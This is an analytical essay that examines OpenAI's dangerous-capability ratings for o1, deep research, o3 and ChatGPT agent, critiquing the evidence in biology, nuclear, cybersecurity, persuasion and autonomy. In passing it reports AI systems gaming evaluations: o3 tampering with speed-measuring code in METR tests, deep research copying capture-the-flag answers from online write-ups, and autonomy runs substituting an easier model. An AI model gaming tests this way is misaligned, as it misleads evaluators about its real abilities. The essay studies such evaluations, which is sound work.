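OpenAI relied on specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, to test whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create new chemical or biological threats. They designed 34 scenarios and judged the results against OpenAI's thresholds, rating 22 Medium, 12 Low and none High. They found that o1 was good at summarising published work on the subject but gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

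This is better evidence than the written tests because the specialists judged the ability that the threshold describes. With zero Highs in 34 scenarios, the rate of High results in similar scenarios could still be as much as 8%, at 95% confidence. The meaning of the 22 Mediums is also unclear, since OpenAI defines Medium by help with known threats. Perhaps they mean that o1 was of some use but not enough.

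### Radiological and nuclear weapons

OpenAI assessed these weapons separately from chemical and biological ones. It trained nine specialists to use its thresholds and checked their understanding with a quiz. The specialists then held 42 conversations with the pre-mitigation o1, trying to get help with weapons, and rated each conversation. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium.

The specialists initially rated four of the conversations High. OpenAI sent these to other experts, and after their reviews all four ended up as Low or Medium. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The reviewers may have had good reasons, but OpenAI asked for a second opinion only when the first rating was High or above. Nobody checked whether a specialist had rated a dangerous conversation too low, which is the more worrying error when the overall verdict is below High.

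OpenAI rated the released o1 Low for these weapons after it refused all the prompts that had led to Medium or High ratings. The Low rating depends on those refusals, because the pre-mitigation model, which lacked o1's safety training, gave help that specialists rated Medium. The argument that o1 was below High still depends on the model's inability to give that level of help, since no conversation with the pre-mitigation model kept a High rating.

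OpenAI used no classified information in these evaluations. It acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps of weapons development, and that a full evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy. Without classified information, testers can't ask some relevant questions, and they may not recognise a secret technique when a model describes it. o1 correctly answered 70% of 87 difficult multiple-choice questions on the subject, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison.

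### Persuasion

OpenAI's main persuasion test for o1 uses posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. o1 wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators rated model and human replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. OpenAI then calculated the chance that a random model reply would be rated higher than a random human reply. For o1 this was roughly 80% to 90%, which OpenAI describes as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It says "clear superhuman performance" would be above the 95th percentile.

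That line doesn't come from the framework, which defines High as being as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI never explains the phrase, but it suggests something like the leader of a national movement. The framework uses "superhuman" for Critical, the level above High.

A model could pass the 95th percentile without being High, since someone can write better than almost everyone on a Reddit forum and still be less persuasive than a national leader. A model might also be High below that percentile, because national leaders have influence partly by reaching millions of people repeatedly. OpenAI said in 2023 that it worried models would make persuasive content almost free. A model at the 85th percentile that holds millions of personal conversations might change more minds than a brilliant speech.

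The 95% line may also have been impossible for any model to cross. A model that got a 5, the top mark, for every reply would only tie with the human replies that also got a 5. If OpenAI compared individual marks and more than 5% of the human replies got a 5, no model could score above 95%. (If ties count as half a win, this would take more than 10% of the human replies.) OpenAI didn't publish the distribution of marks, so we can't tell whether a model could have crossed the line.

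When people chose between short political messages written by the pre-mitigation o1 and by GPT-4o, they preferred o1's 47.1% of the time. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o Medium, so it makes sense to give o1 the same rating if its messages are about equally persuasive.

o1 did improve on GPT-4o in a conversational game in which it tried to trick another AI into saying a codeword, winning about 20 percentage points more often. In another game, it played a con artist and got a payment in 27% of conversations, though it collected only 4% of the available money. OpenAI labels both games "contextual", and in the web version of the card OpenAI (2024) explains that contextual tests do not affect risk levels. That's understandable, because the victim in both games was GPT-4o and not a person. But it left OpenAI without any test of o1 persuading people in conversation, which the High threshold also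 covers.

### Cybersecurity

The Low rating in cybersecurity again depends on capture-the-flag challenges. With 12 attempts at each, o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. GPT-4o had solved 19%, 0% and 1%, with slightly fewer attempts and half as many rounds of commands per attempt. OpenAI says it doesn't use the high-school challenges to assess risk, so only the college and professional results count towards the rating.

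As with GPT-4o, the test doesn't measure how much time the model saves a human operator, which is the basis for Medium (the framework's example is more than half). Suppose an operator's work consists of equally long tasks like these challenges, and o1 does 13% of them alone and is no help with the rest. It would save 13% of the operator's time, far less than half. But if it also saved 43% of the time on each task it couldn't finish, the total would be about half. OpenAI didn't measure how much o1 helps with such tasks. The case for Low is weaker for o1 than for GPT-4o, whose failure on nearly all the harder challenges made large time savings less likely.

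The scores also changed a lot when OpenAI changed its methods. In September, OpenAI reported that the final version of o1-preview solved none of the college challenges. In December, after updating the evaluation, it reported 25% for o1-preview. That 25-point change is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but OpenAI described the new results as differing "slightly" from the old ones.

The claim that o1 was below High is easier to accept. High requires a model to attack well-defended systems by itself, and o1 failed 87% of the professional challenges, even though contest organisers design their systems to be breakable.

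### Autonomy

o1 failed the main tasks in OpenAI's autonomy tests but did well on many of the subtasks. As with GPT-4o, a few attempts passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI checked them by hand and found major parts missing. In several cases, a model had used an easier language model than the one OpenAI had specified.

These failures are good evidence that o1 couldn't qualify as Medium by chaining actions together and acquiring resources. But a model could also qualify through coding, and o1 fixed 40.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified using freely available supporting software, which seems to be all that "well-specified coding tasks" could require. The argument that GPT-4o should have been rated Medium in autonomy is therefore even stronger for o1, and OpenAI again justified the Low rating without mentioning coding.

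o1 was probably still well below High, which requires open-ended, new machine-learning work in a production codebase. OpenAI tested o1 on 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and with ten attempts at each, the released model earned at least a bronze medal in about 24%. Competitions come with a dataset and a scoring rule, while a researcher often has to decide what to measure in the first place. o1 also did well on OpenAI's interview questions for research engineers, but these take about an hour, and OpenAI points out that real research projects take from a month to more than a year. METR found that o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task, though it warned that better supporting software or further training could raise that result.

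## Why was deep research rated Medium on every risk?

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that takes a question, searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI optimised for browsing, and it can read the user's files and run Python code it writes. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025, after Pro subscribers had already received the tool. OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories. Biology and persuasion had already been Medium for o1, while cybersecurity and autonomy rose from Low. No OpenAI model had been rated Medium in cybersecurity before.

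OpenAI writes that deep research passed its "medium indicator threshold" for cybersecurity but fell short of the one for High. It doesn't publish the threshold scores, so readers can only narrow them down from other models released in the same weeks. Two useful comparisons are o3-mini, a small reasoning model whose card OpenAI (2025) published on 31 January, and GPT-4.5, a large chat model whose card OpenAI (2025) published on 27 February.

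| Model | College hacking challenges | Professional hacking challenges | Cybersecurity rating | SWE-bench Verified | Autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13% | 13% | Low | 48% | Low |
| o3-mini | 21% | 21% | Low | 61% or 39%, depending on tools | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 16% | 2% | Low | 38% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | 55% | 47% | Medium | 68% | Medium |
| Deep research, browsing | 91% | 70% | Medium | 68% | Medium |

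### Cybersecurity

The hacking scores again come from capture-the-flag challenges, and a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds in any of 12 attempts. If OpenAI used the same thresholds for all these models, the Medium threshold lies somewhere between o3-mini's scores and those of deep research without browsing. That gap is wide, and a threshold anywhere in it would produce the same ratings.

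Medium is defined by how much time a model saves human operators, which OpenAI again didn't measure. But the rating is easy to accept. Deep research does 47% of the professional challenges alone, without browsing. If an operator's work consists of equally long tasks like these, as assumed for o1, deep research would need to save only about 6% of the time on each remaining task to halve the operator's total time. o1 would have needed to save 43%.

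The claim that deep research was below High is weaker than it was for earlier models. GPT-4o and o1 failed most of the harder challenges, but deep research with browsing solved most of them. OpenAI says these scores are still below its High threshold, so the threshold must be very demanding, at least if it applies to the college challenges, where deep research was only 9 points short of a perfect score.

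OpenAI also argues that the challenges are much easier than real attacks. In a challenge, the player knows that a flaw exists, gets a hint, and works on one well-defined task. A real attacker has to work out which flaws matter, chain several together, and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model did not pose a significant risk to the general public.

These facts about the challenges explain only why a high score doesn't prove that a model is High. They don't show that this model is below High, just as doing well on an easy exam doesn't show that a student would fail a hard one. OpenAI didn't yet have a harder test, but it was planning to build a "cyber range", a simulated network where a model would have to carry out an operation from start to finish, along with smaller exercises that imitate known attackers' techniques.

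Deep research was probably below High anyway, because without browsing it still failed 53% of the professional challenges after 12 attempts. But o1 had failed 87%, so the margin below High had shrunk a lot in under three months.

### Autonomy

o3-mini had been the first model that OpenAI rated Medium on autonomy. OpenAI said the model's result on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, showed that it could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks". This is the coding half of the Medium definition, which OpenAI had left out when it justified rating GPT-4o and o1 Low.

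The o3-mini result depended heavily on the supporting software. With OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files, a slightly different checkpoint of o3-mini fixed 61% of the bugs. The launch candidate, using the publicly available Agentless, fixed 39%. That was worse than o1, which OpenAI now reported at 48% with Agentless, up from 40.9% in o1's own card.

OpenAI was right to rate o3-mini by its better result, since someone misusing the model could build good tools too. But it published no score for o1 with the internal tools. If those tools had helped o1 half as much as they seem to have helped o3-mini, o1 would have scored about 59%. So o1 may have been rated Low and o3-mini Medium mostly because they were tested with different tools.

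Deep research scored 68%, so it clearly belonged at Medium if o3-mini did. It also scored 38 points higher than GPT-4.5 on simplified versions and individual steps of the tasks about setting up servers and acquiring resources.

To explain why deep research was not High, OpenAI reused its sentence about o3-mini word for word, saying that the model "still performs poorly" on tests of real-world machine-learning research. This fitted o3-mini, which scored 0% on a test where a model gets a copy of OpenAI's own code and has to make a change that an employee once made, working from a description. It apparently failed in part because it kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist. But deep research scored higher than every other model on the same test, beating o1 by 30 points.

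There is still a good case that deep research was below High. It earned a medal in only 11% of the Kaggle machine-learning competitions, no better than o1 or o3-mini when each model had one attempt. The test with OpenAI's code also specifies what to change, while High requires open-ended work. But OpenAI should have explained why the large improvement on its most realistic test didn't matter.

### Biology: "on the cusp"

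OpenAI rated deep research Medium in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, the same reason it gave for o1. It also warned that several of its tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would raise their rating to High. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future".

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that o3-mini did not enable non-experts because models "cannot yet replace" hands-on laboratory skills. The deep research card omits this premise and does not explicitly replace it, leaving only written tests and the opinions of experts.

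| Test | o1 | Deep research, best version | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 24% | 28% | Median expert 42% |
| BioLP-Bench | 33% to 34% | Above 38.4% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 57% and 80% | 72% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 59% | 62% | Average human 40% |

ProtocolQA was the only test on which deep research did clearly worse than a typical expert. This result may have kept the rating at Medium, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Also, as with o1, comparing the model with experts doesn't establish how much it helps a beginner.

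Deep research scored only slightly higher than o1, by about four questions on ProtocolQA and about ten on virology. If these tests put deep research on the cusp of High, they put o1 very close to it as well. Yet in December OpenAI had written that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, and it had not warned that o1 was close to High.

Deep research improved more clearly on the long questions about creating a biological threat. Without browsing, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% at each of the five stages. For o3-mini, OpenAI had reported the stages at which the model either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20%. That criterion looks like an indicator threshold, though OpenAI doesn't call it one or say which level it would indicate. OpenAI also says the test is close to saturation, the point where models score too high for the test to distinguish between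 them.

The only evidence in the card that directly concerns novices is a judgment by outside experts. They looked at the test results, used the model a little, and thought that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This is weak support for rating the model Medium rather than High, because it leaves open whether deep research would partly enable the average novice, or fully enable a good one. An expert could give the same answer about a model slightly on either side of the High threshold.

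So the evidence doesn't show whether deep research was "on the cusp" or already over it. To show that, OpenAI would have needed a result that it expected from a High model and didn't get from deep research, and it names none. A laboratory trial with beginners could have provided one, but a later OpenAI post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, still listed such studies as further research. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners with mid-2025 models did no better overall than those with only the internet. This suggests that Medium was right, though OpenAI couldn't have known the trial's result in February.

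The evidence is better about the other way of reaching High, helping an expert develop a novel threat. Specialists from Signature Science tried 31 scenarios with the pre-mitigation model, and none reached High. They found the model meaningfully better than o1 at connecting separate pieces of biological knowledge, but they considered none of its answers both new and technically feasible.

OpenAI reported less evidence on nuclear and radiological weapons for deep research than it had for o3-mini. Ten specialists had 123 conversations with o3-mini and initially rated eight of them High, but further reviews lowered all eight ratings. For deep research, OpenAI reported only two multiple-choice tests. Deep research scored 74% on the harder one, slightly above o1's 70%, and OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully assist in developing these weapons.

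The warning about novices had a practical purpose, because the 2023 framework required OpenAI to prepare stronger security once it forecast that a model would reach High, so that the protections would be ready in time. OpenAI said it was "intensifying" its investment in safeguards. The forecast came true in a sense less than five months later, in July, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution.

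### Persuasion

OpenAI explains the persuasion rating mostly by the product's practical limits. Deep research is slow, uses a lot of computing power and has low usage limits, so someone running a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

That may be so, but the framework defines the levels by how persuasive a model's content is. Deep research resembled o1 on that measure, scoring between the 80th and 90th percentile of human replies on the r/ChangeMyView test, so if o1 was Medium, deep research was too. In one game against GPT-4o, deep research played a con artist and collected 21% of the available money, compared with o1's 4%. In the other, it was worse than GPT-4o at tricking its opponent into saying a codeword.

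Usage limits are also easy to change, and an argument that relies on limited access has to be made again each time access changes. On the day OpenAI published the system card, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month and Pro subscribers got 120, as Willison (2025) noted. OpenAI later offered deep research models to outside developers through its API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*.

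### Looking up the answers

Browsing weakens the step in the argument from a test score to an ability. OpenAI took its hacking challenges from public contests, and players often publish their solutions. A model that can search the web may find a solution and copy the flag without breaking into anything. OpenAI calls this contamination. Developers usually prevent it by keeping test answers out of the training data, but that doesn't help if the model can look them up during the test.

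OpenAI examined the attempts and found that in many of them deep research had discovered crucial steps, or the whole flag, in write-ups of the same challenge. It didn't object to the model reading about other challenges, as a human player might, but it removed the contaminated attempts and recalculated the scores. The figures below are success rates for single attempts because the removals left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid attempts.

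| Challenges | With browsing, all attempts | With browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The correction removes about a third of the college score and 40% of the professional one. The corrected scores are within the margin of error of the model's scores without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking, and that most of the apparent gain came from contamination.

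If deep research looked for write-ups mainly when it was stuck, removing the attempts where it found them would make the corrected scores too high, because it would probably have failed those attempts without help. The run without browsing avoids this problem, and its results agree with the corrected scores, which is reassuring. OpenAI said it was also working on blocking websites that contain answers and writing new, unpublished challenges.

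For most of the other tests, OpenAI compared scores with and without browsing. The difference was 2 points on BioLP-Bench and zero on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the model wasn't finding the answers online. The tacit-knowledge questions had never been online.

Other testers have since found the same behaviour. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describe how GPT-5 found flags or walkthroughs online for three of 40 public hacking tasks, and o3 for one. According to NIST, which houses the centre, at least 0.3% of the logged attempts succeeded this way. Contamination affected deep research far more, which isn't surprising, since OpenAI trained it to search.

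Contamination didn't change the cybersecurity rating. Deep research reached Medium without browsing, and it fell short of High even when OpenAI counted copied answers as successes. Counting them was cautious, because contamination can only make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The corrected scores, however, may understate what a misuser could do, because a misuser can search the same web. Copying a flag has no real-world equivalent, since a company's secrets aren't normally online before it is hacked. But finding a published method and applying it is a large part of ordinary hacking. Many systems run old software with well-known flaws, and the framework's own examples of Medium tasks include "developing a known exploit into an attack". OpenAI removed attempts where the model found the flag together with those where it found only crucial steps, so the relevant score for Medium probably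 lies somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected figures. High concerns finding valuable exploits against hardened targets, where published solutions would help much less, so the corrected figures are closer to the relevant score.

In biology, OpenAI did count the ability to look things up. Browsing raised the model's score on the virology questions, and OpenAI called this a real improvement because the model had found useful information rather than the answers themselves.

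A misuser could also search the web without deep research, so not everything the model finds by searching counts as uplift. To measure the uplift, a test would have to give one group of people a browser and another group both a browser and deep research, then compare how well they attack systems with known flaws, and OpenAI reported no such test.

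## Why was o3 judged below High in all three categories?

OpenAI launched o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, a day after the date on its rewritten framework. Both can search the web, run Python code and work with images while they reason. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any category.

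Because the new framework has no Low or Medium rating, OpenAI only had to show that o3 was not High. In earlier cards, OpenAI also explained which capabilities earned a model a Medium rating, and it repeats some of those explanations in the o3 card. It writes that o3 can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that o3 can "competently execute well-specified coding tasks". OpenAI had used both statements to justify Medium ratings for earlier models. Neither statement helps show that o3 is below High, because a High model could do those things too.

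OpenAI now sets indicative thresholds for its automated tests in advance, which in principle gives the verdict a firmer basis than before. But it published none for o3 and didn't say whether the model had crossed any. If the SAG wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or intensive testing by human experts. OpenAI reported no deep dive in biology. The US and UK governments' AI institutes had early access to o3 to test its biological abilities, but the card doesn't include their findings.

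### Biology

OpenAI based the biology verdict on four sets of written questions, all of which it had used before.

| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Above 20% at each of the five stages, without safety training | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | One version above the median expert, the others below | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% (57% in o1's card) |
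| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above 63%, but not above 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |

The most important result is on ProtocolQA, the only test on which deep research had done clearly worse than a typical expert. Deep research had scored 28%. The version of o3 that beat the median expert could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's policy is to test with the best available tools and almost no refusals, so this is the version that should count.

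OpenAI warns that people may have discussed the ProtocolQA questions online, which could have raised o3's score. o3's lead over the median expert may also be small. In August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still ranked o3 first on this test but placed every model below the median expert. OpenAI may have used a different version of o3 for that comparison.

Even so, o3 had now matched or beaten typical people on every test for which OpenAI published a human score. It still scored below only the consensus scores, which combine several experts' knowledge. On a related test, the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 did twice as well as expert virologists, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*.

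High scores on written tests don't show that a model is High, either. Epoch AI points out that AI systems have overtaken experts on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and are close to perfect scores on many of them. Such tests can no longer separate a model that could help a novice make a weapon from one that couldn't. But an inability argument needs a test that a dangerous model would pass and this model fails, and OpenAI didn't identify one in biology. Stein-Perlman (2025) concludes in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that o3's results "certainly don't seem to rule it out", where "it" means dangerous biological capability.

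OpenAI came close to conceding this when it repeated its February warning, citing the deep research card, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. By April, however, o3 scored at least 14 percentage points higher than deep research on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also changed the threshold to compare a model's help with the tools of 2021, which should, if anything, make High easier to reach. If deep research was on the cusp in February, o3 was either even closer to the threshold or already over it, and OpenAI didn't explain how it could tell which.

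The category also includes chemical weapons, for which OpenAI reported no tests. It used the biology results as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe. That is a sensible reason to test biology first, but a model reaches High if it enables novices to make known threats of either kind. A model might give enough help with a chemical weapon but not with a biological one, so OpenAI had to assume this wasn't true of o3.

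The best evidence that the verdict was right came later, from a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Access to o3 and other models gave beginners no clear advantage, though the trial was too small to settle the matter. Three months after launching o3, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, even though the agent performed much like o3 on the company's dangerous-capability tests, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*.

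A below-High model needs no Safeguards Report, but OpenAI still gave o3 and o4-mini a monitor, a separate reasoning system that looks for biological and chemical risks and can block answers. Outside testers had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous help and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI ran the monitor's blocking rules on those conversations, the monitor missed four. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't simulate attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relies on human monitoring to catch them. The monitor reduces the danger if the biology rating is wrong, but it isn't evidence that the rating is right.

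A mistake in o3's rating could also have affected other releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used o3 as a point of comparison when deciding whether to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on everything else. The researchers noted that o3 was below High, and their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. If o3 was actually High, the finding that gpt-oss was slightly weaker is much less reassuring.

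### Cybersecurity

The case is better in cybersecurity because OpenAI had a new test that o3 failed.

On the old test, the capture-the-flag challenges, o3 did much better than OpenAI's earlier o-series models. With 12 attempts at each challenge and no browsing, it solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better tool use and an ability to benefit from longer attempts. It wrote that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level, without saying what would be sufficient. OpenAI also wrote that it compares these scores with thresholds "established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework contains no such numbers. Stein-Perlman likewise complains that OpenAI doesn't say what performance would indicate a dangerous model.

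The new test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The model gets a goal and access to one machine. Unlike in a capture-the-flag challenge, it has to explore the network, work out which weaknesses matter, and combine them in the right order.

OpenAI built two ranges. The larger one imitates a small online shop, where the attacker has to get from an ordinary machine to the shop's web server and then to sensitive data in cloud storage. The weaknesses are realistic and already known, so the hard part is finding and combining them. The smaller range has only two machines and a less realistic flaw. OpenAI designed it to be easier in order to detect weaker abilities.

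The models attempted each range in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of the attack, and with part of the code needed to carry it out. Both o3 and o4-mini completed both ranges fairly reliably with the code, but neither completed either range without it. Earlier models had struggled with the shop even with the code, partly because they didn't always read it properly.

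OpenAI ran 30 trials of the shop and 16 of the smaller range in each setting. If the trials were independent, no successes in 30 would put the success rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence, and no successes in 16 would put it below about 17%. o4-mini also came close to succeeding on the smaller range, where it reached every intermediate milestone unaided but failed to exploit the final flaw.

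These failures support the verdict because the ranges are easy by professional standards. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for their expanded set of five, but they expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all of them. They argue that a poor result strongly suggests that a model lacks skills needed for autonomous attacks, though a good result would not prove that it is High. This makes the test suitable for an inability argument, since a model that can't break into a small shop through known weaknesses is very unlikely to be able to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

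But a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI concluded from the ranges that o3 does not pose "a high autonomous operations risk", which does not rule out this second route. The evidence on the second route comes from the capture-the-flag challenges and from tests by Pattern Labs, an outside security company. In Pattern Labs' tests, o3 succeeded 29% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and across all types of challenge it solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

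This makes it likely that o3 was below High by the second route too, though four hard challenges is a small sample. The rating is also uncertain because the threshold begins with removing bottlenecks to "scaling" cyber operations. An attacker who can write the code for an attack once might use o3 to adapt it and run it against many similar networks. The runs with partial code suggest that o3 was becoming useful for this, but OpenAI didn't test whether o3 could reuse one attack on different targets.

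### Self-improvement

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI tested how well the models did engineering tasks on their own. It did not report a comparison of its researchers' output with and without o3, which would have measured the effect directly.

Both models did very well on short tasks. They got nearly perfect scores on OpenAI's coding interview questions, and o3 without safety training fixed 71% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI argues that this work is much simpler than a competent research assistant's, and that the models "perform poorly" on more realistic or open-ended tasks.

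OpenAI had three tests of that kind:

- **Changes to OpenAI's own code.** On this test, which OpenAI had also used for deep research, o3 succeeded 44% of the time, more than any earlier model, and o4-mini succeeded 39% of the time.
- **SWE-Lancer.** This consists of real freelance software jobs, each worth what the client paid for it. All the models earned well below the $500,800 on offer.
- **PaperBench.** The model has to reproduce 20 recent AI research papers from scratch, including the code and experiments. o3 scored 18%, o4-mini 24% and o1 23%.

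A good mid-career engineer could presumably make most of the changes that OpenAI's employees had made, so o3's score of 44% suggests that it couldn't replace one. But OpenAI describes the test as a measure of progress towards automating a research engineer's job, which makes it harder to call that score poor. Mowshowitz also noted that a model could help researchers as much overall as an assistant would without being able to do the assistant's job. For example, it might fail at half of an engineer's tasks but do the other half in minutes, for every researcher at once. OpenAI had to assume that such advantages didn't make up for o3's failures.

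Oddly, o3 did worse on PaperBench than its predecessor, o1. That may reflect how o3 handled this particular test more than its ability to do research. OpenAI also counted only one attempt per task, and Stein-Perlman objects that real users can often try several times and keep the best result. When Google DeepMind recalculated its own score on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

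The outside evidence supports OpenAI's verdict more clearly. METR estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half. This was better than METR had projected from earlier trends, but research projects take months. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 over 15 days and found that the model tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its speed. METR counted successful cheating as failure. It did not think the results indicated a significant catastrophic risk, though it warned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance.

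So o3 was probably below High in self-improvement, by a wider margin than in biology. Wallace and colleagues later wrote that existing models were "solidly below" High in both self-improvement and cybersecurity. But OpenAI had no score at which the rating would have changed, or at least published none, and the size of the margin is a matter of judgment.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI reported no persuasion tests for o3 because it had removed the category the day before. It explained that the framework covers only severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It planned to deal with persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence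 operations. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI had used a similar definition of severe harm in 2023, when persuasion was a category, so the definition can't fully explain why persuasion was dropped. OpenAI had since added a list of five criteria. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say which of these persuasion fails. It also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which is for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm.

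Mowshowitz thought only the last criterion could explain the decision, and argued that it doesn't fit. People normally remedy a harm after they notice it, but a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them that nothing is wrong. He accepted that society could handle the milder risks, but thought it couldn't handle those at the old Critical level. He wanted persuasion to be at least a research category so that OpenAI would keep measuring it before it became dangerous.

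A year later, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence about AI persuasion. It compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a person or an AI, without being told which. AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

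This doesn't show that OpenAI should have rated GPT-4o, o1 or deep research High. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, mostly with newer models. They included ChatGPT-4o, but probably a later version than the one OpenAI rated, and the main results combine several models. The old High threshold required a model to be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which is different from being more persuasive than a debater in a 14-minute chat with a stranger.

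The study does cast doubt on the test behind the ratings of o1 and deep research. AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. OpenAI had compared single replies on a Reddit forum, where people can take their time and write at length. That comparison would largely miss an advantage that depends on writing quickly in a conversation.

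Hackenburg and colleagues also surveyed participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which supports OpenAI's view that the harm can be remedied. But this was the effect of a single conversation, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make it last. Even if the effect fades, a person who votes or sends money while persuaded can't undo it a few months later.

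## Why was ChatGPT agent treated as High in biology without proof?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, three months after o3. The model belongs to the same family as o3 but has more tools. It can search many sources as deep research does, operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and run code in a terminal. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it has no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the card describes the High threshold. The company treated the launch as High anyway, as a precaution.

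ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as High, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous and had to rely on safeguards. But Stein-Perlman found that the agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. If the scores hardly changed, something else must explain the different rating.

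### The automated tests

OpenAI used the same four sets of written biology questions as for o3. It showed most of the models' scores only in charts, but in the text it gave the human scores and described how the models compared with them.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | o3 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Above 20% at each of the five stages | Above 20% at each of the five stages | Not given |
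| Virology troubleshooting | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | Above 40% | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Highest of all models, but below 42% | Below the agent (43% in April) | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |

ProtocolQA is the only one of these tests on which OpenAI says the agent beat every earlier model, but even that result fits poorly with treating the agent as High. In April, o3 scored 43%, narrowly beating the median expert, and OpenAI judged it below High. OpenAI then did more to remove contamination, and o3's score fell below the median, which probably also explains why the gpt-oss card ranked o3 below the median in August. OpenAI treated the agent as High even though it scored below 43%.

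The correction makes the April verdict on o3 look somewhat better. It also means these four results could not have justified the change from "below High" to "High".

### The comparison with novices

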